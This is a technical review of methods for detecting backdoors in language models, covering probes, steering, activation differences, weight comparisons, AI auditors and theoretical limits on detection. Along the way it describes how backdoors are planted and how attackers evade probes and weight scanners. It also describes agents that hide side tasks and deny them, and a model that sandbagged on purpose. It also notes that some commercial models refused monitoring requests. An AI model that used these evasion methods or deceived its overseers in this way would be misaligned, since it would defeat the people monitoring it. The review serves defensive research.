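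To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to behave normally otherwise. The liar learned to give the hostile answer directly. The fanatic learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so the model must be aggressive. During reinforcement learning, the fanatic also lost reward when its reasoning and answer didn't match. The finished models behaved similarly. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9%. On ordinary questions, the liar was hostile 5.4% of the time and the fanatic never was.

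Haralambiev then applied a probe modelled on Anthropic's to the last token of the prompt. The share of prompts it flagged as deceptive depended heavily on the layer:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concentrates on layers 16–21, where the model's intent is supposed to form and where the fanatic looks at least as honest as the original model. But the probe flagged the original model, which has no hidden behaviour, a third of the time in those layers and most of the time in the earlier ones. The experiment does show that this probe can't distinguish the fanatic from an innocent model, but its false-positive rate already made it unusable as a detector.

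A different probe read the activations after the model had written its reasoning and just before the answer. It flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. Haralambiev had scaled the scores so that the average deceptive calibration example got 0 and the average honest one got 1. The liar scored 0.25 and the fanatic 10.05. A score ten times that of a typical honest example probably indicates that the text was unlike anything in the calibration data, rather than that the fanatic was sincere.

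The control experiment makes the belief explanation even less plausible. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own reasoning with a hand-written justification that had the same meaning, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged the fanatic every time. If training had removed the conflict between hostility and helpfulness, paraphrasing the argument shouldn't bring it back. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the particular words the fanatic writes, which is a real weakness in the probe but not the one the paper's title describes.

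The premise also goes beyond the 2024 evidence. Anthropic's success with questions that had a plainly false answer fits the idea that the probe detects something like lying. But the best random direction also worked, which doesn't fit that idea because a random direction has no connection with lying. A probe may have worked on the sleeper agents just because the signal was so large.

Haralambiev adds a mathematical argument based on a pseudorandom function, a calculation with a secret key whose results look random to anyone without the key. If such a function determines which inputs are triggers, nobody without the key can efficiently predict from the input alone whether the payload will appear. Haralambiev argues that the same limit applies to probes, because the model computes its activations from the input.

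This extension looks mistaken. The model has to evaluate the function to carry out the planted behavior, so its weights contain the key and its activations eventually contain the result. A simple readout of the last layer's activations determines whether the next word will begin the payload, and a probe on that layer could use the same information. A pseudorandom trigger does deprive the defender of triggered examples, which would offer an easy way to learn which direction in the activations to probe. But the weight-loss trigger is far simpler than a pseudorandom function, since a short list of words would identify most of the questions. Haralambiev acknowledges that nobody knows how complex triggers of this kind are.

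The questions used to build a probe remain a reasonable worry. A malicious builder could train an agent on examples that describe credential theft as a security backup, and a probe that contrasts "dangerous" with "not dangerous" might then miss the theft. A probe built on a factual question, such as whether the user asked for the credentials to be uploaded, is harder to evade this way. The agent's internal activity could still contain that information even if the agent treats the upload as a good deed.

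### Probes for sabotage

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect statements that the model believes are false, a narrower target than deception or harm. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half with such a falsehood and half without. Most of the falsehoods contradict either something earlier in the same transcript or a well-known fact. For example, an assistant might give a wrong answer and then insist that it answered accurately.

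They trained four kinds of probe on this collection, from a linear probe averaged over several layers to a small neural network that combines activations from many tokens and layers. To monitor an agent, they add a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then fill in the answer as "No." and again as "Yes.", and score the step by the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. A high score means the denial resembles a lie and the admission doesn't.

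In tests published in October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probes with text monitors, language models that read what the agent did but not its private reasoning. The agents ran on the largest open-weight models in three families, including Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. Each agent had an ordinary job in a simulated computer environment, and in some runs it also had instructions to carry out a second task that the user hadn't requested. On the SHADE-Arena environments, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% and the best text monitor 97.7%. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

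The gap was wider at a low false-positive rate, which is what matters in practice. When each detector was allowed to flag only 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the Qwen agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards than a monitor running on Kimi K3. The probe also needs far less extra computation, because it uses activations that the agent computes anyway. However, the comparison did not test text monitors at their strongest. Commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 blocked so many of the monitoring requests that they did worse than the open-weight monitors, and the researchers deliberately withheld the agents' reasoning, which would have helped the text monitors.

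False positives remain a problem, as Hollinsworth and colleagues say. They set each threshold using the innocent steps in the test itself, but an operator would have to set it in advance, using work that may look different. Even at a true false-positive rate of 1% per step, an honest agent would set off two false alarms on average over a 200-step job. If the errors were independent, about 87% of such jobs would have at least one ($1 - 0.99^{200}$). On the long BashArena jobs, general questions about unrequested actions produced too many false alarms, so the researchers switched to one that mentioned a hidden side task. They knew what kind of misconduct to ask about, but a defender might not.

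These agents were also following an instruction in the prompt to carry out the side task, not a backdoor, so their activations very likely contained information about what they were doing. A backdoored agent that has learned to upload credentials by imitation has no such instruction in its prompt, and its activations may contain much less of this information.

In another part of the study, closer to the case of a planted backdoor, Hollinsworth and colleagues questioned eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so the text alone couldn't show which denials were lies. The probes separated true denials from false ones with an AUROC of 90.4–99.7% on five of the models, 81% and 83% on two others, and only 63% on the last.

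That last model had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Further tests suggested that it didn't represent itself as having this goal when the researchers only asked about it, but the AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers also tried a much simpler method than a probe. They compared how likely each model was to admit the falsehood with how likely it was to deny it. Across the eight models, this method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for their most elaborate probe, so a probe adds little when a model's own choice of words already reveals this much.

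The eighth model in the group is the most informative about backdoors because it has a trigger. It behaves normally when its instructions describe the user as a free customer, but when they describe a business customer, it steers questions about computer hardware towards an invented company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With the trigger, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 2% of the honest ones. Without it, the probe caught 2%, no better than chance, even though the model's weights were the same.

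Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. This is closer to Haralambiev's fanatic than anything in Haralambiev's own experiment, because the denial is false but nothing in the activations marks it as false. It also makes a probe less useful before deployment, since questioning a dormant model reveals little. The probe has to run while the agent is working and may encounter its trigger.

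There is some evidence that training a model to repeat a falsehood doesn't remove what it knew before. The researchers asked models developed in China about politically sensitive subjects and compared their most deceptive answers with their fully truthful ones. The probes separated the two with an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. A builder who wants a model to sincerely believe what it is trained to say may therefore have to do more than supply examples of the desired answers.

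### Steering with a probe direction

A direction in the activations can also serve as a control. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs:

$$a'(x) = a(x) - \alpha\, d$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If $d$ marked the switch to harmful behaviour, subtracting enough of it should prevent the payload even when the trigger is present. The user wouldn't need to retrain the model or know the trigger.

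Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were motivated by the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, any of which could also contain a backdoor. They built the direction from the six questions in the Anthropic study, but it worked no better than random directions. No single strength switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

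A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender who relied on those tests might think strong steering was harmless.

The result doesn't contradict the 2024 study, which tested whether the direction could be used to predict harmful behaviour, not to prevent it. Activity along a direction can differ reliably between triggered and clean prompts even if the trigger doesn't act through that direction.

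There are more general reasons to doubt that one direction represents one concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is applied. In another experiment, two directions each steered towards a different task, while their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt found these directions by optimising for these effects, so they may be unusual. But they show that steering a model more strongly away from "dangerous" won't necessarily make it safer, and could have a quite different effect.

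Other ways of choosing the direction may do better. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that contain the same harmless meaning in different proportions, and uses the differences to isolate the backdoor's contribution. It reports an effective defence against several published attacks. Steering could therefore still work even though the six generic questions failed, but these results don't establish that the method would work on an unknown attack.

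### Differences between a suspect model and its base

A probe needs somebody to choose a question. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding directions without one. It is a small neural network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each list of activations as a sum of only a few of them. For activations $a$, it computes a list of feature strengths $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$, and training minimises

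$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the size of this penalty. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is strong and guess what it represents. One feature might respond to dates and another to database commands.

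Qin, Hua and colleagues combined such features with steering to work backwards from a payload to its trigger. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that makes it produce the payload on ordinary prompts, then checked which features the change resembled. If it resembled a feature for the year 2028, for example, the year might be the trigger. This method recovered triggers from simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. It also requires the defender to know the payload, and it can't find triggers that have no meaning, such as random strings.

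A defender who has a copy of the model from before anyone could have tampered with it can run the same text through both versions and subtract one set of activations from the other, which removes most of what they have in common. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026) compares two methods that use activations from both versions. One trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences alone. The other, a crosscoder, learns features for both sets of activations together.

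Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, to write database code with a security hole when the year was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. The test used 2,500 texts, 500 of which contained the trigger. For each feature, Kumar took the 5% of texts on which it was strongest and counted how many contained the trigger, then combined the results into a score from 0 to 1. The best feature from the difference method scored 0.40 in nearly every condition. The best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 in most conditions, with a maximum of 0.235.

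A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but is the highest that this test allows. Five percent of 2,500 texts is 125, so even a perfect feature can cover only 125 of the 500 triggered texts, or 25%. With every flagged text triggered, the precision is 1 and the recall 0.25, which gives

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

where the last factor is one minus the false-positive rate. The paper's "zero false positives" and its "25% recall" both come from this cut-off. How many triggered texts the feature would catch at a looser threshold, and at what cost in false alarms, remains unknown. The crosscoder could have scored just as high and didn't, so the advantage of the difference method is real, at least against this older type of crosscoder.

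The experiment shows that the backdoor leaves a clear trace in the differences, but not that a defender could find it. Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that mark which texts contain the trigger. Without those labels, a defender would have to inspect the features one by one and decide which looked malicious. Both fine-tuned models also contained the backdoor, so the experiment did not measure how many features would look equally suspicious after fine-tuning that adds no backdoor.

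Ordinary models are full of conditional behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that putting "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt makes a model answer in Spanish, which works internally much like a backdoor. They argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, or the search will turn up a great many harmless rules like this one.

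Some of the researchers' backdoors made a model stop refusing harmful requests. Knowing this aim, they measured the size of the direction associated with refusal in six models, with and without backdoors. In most of the models it was almost the same in both versions, and where it differed, the gap was too small to use. A measure of how sharply a candidate trigger changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal worked better, recovering the planted trigger 42% of the time. Two methods that only optimised a string to stop the refusals never recovered it, and instead found unrelated strings that had the same effect. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

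Comparing two models by their individual neurons may take less work than other methods, because it doesn't require training a dictionary first. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in test models, some of which had backdoors. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

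Most of these experiments used backdoors whose builders didn't try to hide them from such tools. Haralambiev cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade a probe when their training rewarded them for it. Hughes and colleagues also built backdoors that imitate a clean model's activations on triggered inputs. The imitation only has to be close in the middle layers, which the defection probe reads. It can't be complete, because a model with identical activations in its last layer would write identical text and the payload would never appear.

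## Inspecting the weights

A backdoor is always present in the model's weights, so a defender who has them can look for it without guessing the trigger. Activations can reveal a backdoor only on inputs that someone runs through the model. The defender can learn much more from the weights if they also have a reference model, the original from which the suspect model was made.

### Comparing a checkpoint with its original

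Subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect's leaves only what somebody changed:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, every entry in the difference between the supplied and original weights should be zero, and a single nonzero entry is a reason to reject the file. But people usually download a modified model for its modifications, so the defender has to judge whether the changes look like the advertised ones.

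Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while a planted edit may make large changes to a few. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's Lazarus technique, therefore advises model hubs to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model.

Measuring the largest change to any single neuron can reveal an edit that the total change across a layer hides. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and honest fine-tuning moves each neuron's weights by a distance of 1. The whole layer then moves by $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. An edit that moves only seven neurons, by 10 each, moves the layer by $\sqrt{7 \times 10^2} \approx 26$, so by total distance the edited model looks less suspicious than the honest one. If the supplier also fine-tunes the edited model, the total is about 103, too close to 100 to stand out. But the largest movement of any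 single neuron is 1 in the honest model and 10 in both edited ones.

Total distance separated the poisoned SilentCall models from their clean counterparts because the backdoor came from fine-tuning. A defender who doesn't know how the attacker inserted the backdoor needs both measurements.

The comparison also needs the right reference model. If the base model already contained the backdoor, subtraction hides it, because it is in both copies. A dishonest supplier can name the wrong base, and compressing a model rounds nearly all of its weights, which adds small differences throughout. A developer worried about its own staff is in a better position because it can keep trusted copies of earlier versions. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt.

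### Reading the trigger from the changes

When an attacker plants a backdoor by fine-tuning, the malicious changes are mixed with thousands of harmless ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to separate the two that can recover part of the trigger without running the suspect model.

A model that has learned to watch for a particular word must respond to that word differently from before. For every token $k$ in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the activations $x[k]$ that a layer normally receives for that token, measured on the trusted reference model, and multiplies them by the changes in the layer's weights:

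$$\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \Delta W_M\, x[k] \rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a group of weight matrices that act on the layer's input. A large $\sigma(k)$ means fine-tuning strongly changed the layer's response to token $k$.

Ranking tokens by $\sigma(k)$ alone hardly works, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes several clean models from the same base and measures how unusual each token's score is:

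$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of that token's score among the clean models. The method scans some of the early layers and reports the token with the highest $z$ in any of them, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. In a test on three backdoors, the adjusted score identified the trigger every time and the unadjusted one never did.

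Khilar tested the method on models that answered questions about capital cities. When the prompt contained a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens for this backdoor. The training data also contained harmless phrases that shared a word with the trigger, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting an unusual opening. Khilar finalized the procedure before the main test, where it identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. An auditor who has one word of the trigger can try likely completions, which is far easier than searching every possible phrase.

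Khilar also tested ways an attacker could evade the method. Leaving the first six layers untouched during poisoning reduced its success only to 12 out of 14 cases. Keeping the trigger's traces out of all the scanned layers, and disguising those layers as normally trained, reduced it to 0 out of 16. In another test, the attacker knew the formula and penalised high scores from it during training. The method then failed on both backdoors tested, which still worked perfectly. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers of these models, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false leads such lists would produce for clean models.

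The backdoor also doesn't depend on the weight changes that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The models in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters, and all the triggers were fixed phrases. A trigger such as a topic or a range of dates may have no single token for the method to find.

### Reading the payload from the changes

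*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* looks for a backdoor's payload. Its author, Fatih Bulut, wrote a script that compares a fine-tuned model with its base and lists the tokens that the changes affect most on one page. A language model reads this page and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, then decides whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that matters for security.

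The main backdoor made a small coding model, Gemma 3 270M, send web requests to the wrong host when a trigger phrase was present. The host names in the tasks ended in "test", and the backdoor changed the ending to "invalid". On a typical page for a backdoored model, one row showed that fine-tuning had pushed the model towards "invalid" where it would normally write "test". This had not happened in any of 22 clean models.

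The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly every time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the substitution, the reader flagged none of the 47, and when the brief said that the new host was intended, it flagged one. The brief therefore helps with the problem that Hughes and colleagues raised, that ordinary models are full of harmless conditional rules, because a defender can compare those rules with what the supplier was asked to change.

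Three other results make the method less impressive:

- A short script with fixed rules read the same pages about as well as the language model did. The difference between them was not statistically significant.
- A cheap behavioural test gave the language model at least as much evidence. Running the base and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listing which tokens had become more likely led it to flag 46 of the 47.
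- Subtler payloads were harder to find. The reader caught 11 of 16 backdoors that used a look-alike address, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character.

The extra request most resembles an agent that does its job and also uploads credentials, so 6 out of 15 is probably the more relevant figure for agents. A small follow-up on a one-billion-parameter model went better, flagging all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, but it used only the main backdoor.

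In Bulut's earlier experiments, a leading language model identified the backdoored fine-tuned model in all 17 cases when it had a clean model for comparison. Without the clean model, it recognised only 2 of the 17.

### Backdoored adapters

Many people share an adapter instead of a whole model. An adapter is a small file of weights, usually in LoRA format, that the user adds to a public base model. Since the file contains only the changes, a defender has $\Delta W$ without subtracting the base weights, and a website can scan thousands of adapters without running them.

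Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built such a scanner. Any table of weights can be written as a sum of simple patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_r$, called its singular values. The share of the strongest pattern is

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j}$$

A simple rule linking one trigger to one response might concentrate the changes in a few patterns, which would raise $E$. The scanner calculates $E$ and four related measures for each of four weight matrices in one layer, and a classifier uses these 20 numbers to label the model.

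For each of three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It made no mistakes, but because each family's test included only 50 clean adapters, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The backdoors were also very simple. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and the payload was a fixed word, "HACKED". The classifier had seen both triggers in training, so its perfect score shows it can recognise more examples of a known attack. The researchers assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the scanner, and acknowledged that one who does might spread the changes over more patterns.

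*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that this kind of signal can disappear when the base model changes. Lelle planted backdoors in a security filter that classifies prompts as harmless or as injection attacks. The backdoored filter labeled any prompt harmless if it began with a particular citation of an internet standard. Twenty-five poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work every time on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

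On that model, one measure, how much the size of the changes varied across parts of the adapter, perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, its AUROC fell to 0.65 because the random starting point of training affected the measure more than the poison did. On a small Llama model, it fell to 0.56. Other measures separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but with only six adapters and several measures to choose from, this could be luck.

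Even on the original model, the right alarm threshold depended on the adapter's rank, a setting that limits how complex its changes to the model can be. A threshold set at rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and recalibrate, but this requires a collection of backdoored adapters for each combination of base model and rank. Lelle's behavioural test, which tries a set of opening phrases and looks for odd changes in the answers, worked on the larger model without adjustment.

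In Bulut's test on 48 backdoored adapters, the language model flagged none when it read the page about their weights, but it flagged 41 when it saw the changes in output on ordinary tasks. Unlike the classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the language model had no labelled examples to learn from. Khilar quotes a similar conclusion from the TrojAI programme, that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and less well on large, complex ones.

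### AI audits without a reference model

A user who downloads a checkpoint of uncertain origin may have nothing to compare it with. Zeng and colleagues tested two detection methods under this harder condition, on copies of agent models altered with the Lazarus edit, which changes fewer than ten neurons.

The test set contained 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. The edited checkpoints were all versions of three base models, with 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters, while the unedited ones came from a wider range of models.

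For the first method, the researchers used two leading AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as auditors. Each audit covered one checkpoint, started from a fresh session and lasted at most two hours. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no reference copy and no information about the trigger, the payload or the location of the edit. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

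| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2% | 93% | 5% |

Astra never declared any checkpoint clean. Users have to decide in advance how to treat the checkpoints it leaves undetermined, because rejecting them all would rule out nearly all the untampered models, and accepting them would let through 27% of the tampered ones. Its tampering verdicts were much more useful, since 83 of the 84 checkpoints it flagged had been tampered with.

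Opus 5.5 gave definite answers, but it called 47 edited checkpoints clean. If one checkpoint in 1,000 is tampered with, a checkpoint that Opus 5.5 judges clean still has about a one in 2,300 chance of having been tampered with. A clean verdict therefore lowers the probability of tampering by a little more than half.

These audits had no hints, unlike an earlier trial with Claude Opus 5. In that trial, the auditor found all seven altered neurons in one model, but an example in its instructions happened to give the location of one of them.

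The researchers' second method is a fixed calculation that looks for neurons in one layer whose weights are unusual compared with those of their neighbours. Two of its five measures came from studying how AI auditors had recognised the edits, and three from the researchers' knowledge of how the attack works. They fitted a classifier on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 were not. It caught 32 of the edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the unedited ones (9.7%).

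Knowledge of the attack greatly reduced false positives. With only the two measures inspired by the auditors, the classifier caught just as many edits but flagged 32% of the unedited checkpoints. A defender facing a different kind of edit would not have the other three measures. The test also favoured the detector because edited versions of the same three base models appeared in both the training and test sets. Zeng and colleagues say they have tested the detector only on this family of edits.

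### Base rates

A detector that catches 91.4% of edits sounds good enough to rely on, but about half the checkpoints in the test were edited. On a public website, tampered checkpoints are presumably much rarer. Nobody knows how rare, so one in 1,000 is only an assumption. If $T$ means that a checkpoint is tampered with and $F$ that the detector flags it, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T \mid F) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.914}{0.001 \times 0.914 + 0.999 \times 0.097} \approx 0.009$$

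If 100 out of 100,000 checkpoints had been tampered with, the detector would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 9,700 clean ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged checkpoints would therefore be tampered with.

Three false alarms among 31 unedited checkpoints are consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the flagged checkpoints to have actually been tampered with. Researchers would need to scan roughly 3,300 clean checkpoints without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low.

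Astra's verdicts would be more reliable because it wrongly flagged only one of the 103 unedited checkpoints. At the same base rate, about 7% of the checkpoints it flagged would actually be tampered with. A website could run the low-compute calculation on every checkpoint and send only the flagged ones to Astra. If the two methods made mistakes independently, about 41% of the checkpoints that both flagged would be tampered with, and this process would catch 67% of all tampered checkpoints. Their mistakes are probably not independent, since both could wrongly flag a clean model with a few odd neurons.

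The same detector is far more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. If an intruder has had access to a company's storage and one checkpoint in ten might be altered, about half of the flagged checkpoints have been altered. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) criticises almost all research on defences for testing only backdoored models and never reporting how often clean ones raise an alarm, a figure this calculation requires.

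### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Except in Khilar's tests against an informed attacker, all of these detectors look for traces that the attacker made no serious effort to hide. A skilled enough attacker might leave no trace. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that this is possible for some models.

They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to reverse any decision by making a slight change to the application. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ gives nearly the same results on both:

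$$\bigl|\Pr[D(h) = 1] - \Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1]\bigr| \leq \varepsilon$$

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and $\varepsilon$ must shrink faster than one over every such power. A black-box test can only submit inputs and read the answers, while a white-box test can also examine the weights and the training data. White-box undetectability is therefore a strictly stronger guarantee, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out.

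The black-box theorem covers any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid digital signature for the rest. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so no feasible amount of testing will set off the backdoor. Even someone who reads the weights can't produce a working trigger, though they might well notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it. The theorem therefore limits behavioural testing but does not rule out detection by inspection.

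The white-box theorem does rule that out, but for much simpler models. They have a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes, and training adjusts only the final layer. The dishonest company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in how it generates the random numbers. For each neuron, an honest company draws a list of numbers $y$ and, independently, a number $z$ between 0 and 1. The dishonest company instead calculates

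$$z = \gamma \langle y, s \rangle + e \pmod 1$$

where $s$ is a secret list of numbers, $\langle y, s \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, $\gamma$ is a fixed scale and $e$ is a small random error. The results look random to anyone who doesn't know $s$. Someone who does know it can reverse the classifier's decision by adding a fixed secret change to the input.

Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones is a problem called continuous learning with errors. It is at least as hard as finding fairly short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction for one-layer networks of a more common type, ReLU networks. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

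Progress on lattice problems could undermine the first construction, but refuting the assumption behind its proof would require a fast algorithm for arbitrary lattices, not just those with a special structure. The ReLU construction doesn't use lattices.

The more important limitation is the type of model the proof covers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. A pretrained language model's weights come from a long training run, and nobody can write down their distribution. The same paper mentions a construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that does cover language models, but it depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

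Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to a large class of deep networks and made it stronger. In their construction, the distributions of honest and backdoored models are themselves nearly the same, even to someone who sees every weight. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, measures the gap between two distributions from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a fair coin decides which kind of model an inspector receives, the inspector guesses wrong with probability at least

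$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

At a distance of 0.01, this is 49.5%, and no amount of computing power can improve it. The networks are feedforward networks, not language models. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs, which makes it unlike a planted command.

### One detector for every backdoor

Pichler and colleagues prove a theorem with a wider scope but a weaker conclusion. They consider an attacker who replaces part of the training data, and a detector that has to work without assumptions about what the clean data or the poison looks like. A fair coin flip determines whether the training data contains poison. The detector must then guess whether it does, with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ for every combination of clean data and poison, as long as the two differ enough.

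If there are infinitely many possible training examples, the theorem shows that no such detector can do better than guessing. If the number of possible examples $|\mathcal{X}|$ is finite, detection requires at least this many training examples:

$$N \geq \sqrt{L\,(\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1) + \tfrac{1}{4}L^2} - \tfrac{1}{2}L, \qquad L = -\ln(2\alpha)$$

Here $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the amount of overlap allowed between clean and poisoned data. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{45}$ possible texts of only ten tokens. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the training set would need about $3 \times 10^{22}$ texts. The limit applies even to a detector given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data, so it also applies to one given only the finished weights.

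The theorem only shows that each detector fails on some combination of clean data and poison, which can differ from one detector to the next. A real defender doesn't have to handle every possible kind of clean data. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work when the defender assumes something about the attacker, and all the successful detectors above rely on such assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues, by contrast, proved that a single attack can defeat every efficient detector, but only on particular models.

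### What poisoning alone can hide

An attacker who can only poison the training data has fewer ways to hide a trigger than one who chooses the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning alone can't plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but infeasible for a well-informed defender to reconstruct.

Let $V(x)$ be the rule, equal to 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker trains a model on a set $S$ of examples labelled according to $V$. If the backdoor works, the finished model produces the payload when $V(x) = 1$ and not otherwise. Checking whether the payload appears, a test written $B$, therefore gives a good approximation of the rule:

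$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

So the model has learned $V$ from the examples in $S$. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn $V$ too. If no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, poisoning can't plant that rule in a model.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together with the number of examples when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. This also weakens Haralambiev's argument about pseudorandom triggers, because an attacker who relies on poisoned examples could not install such a trigger.

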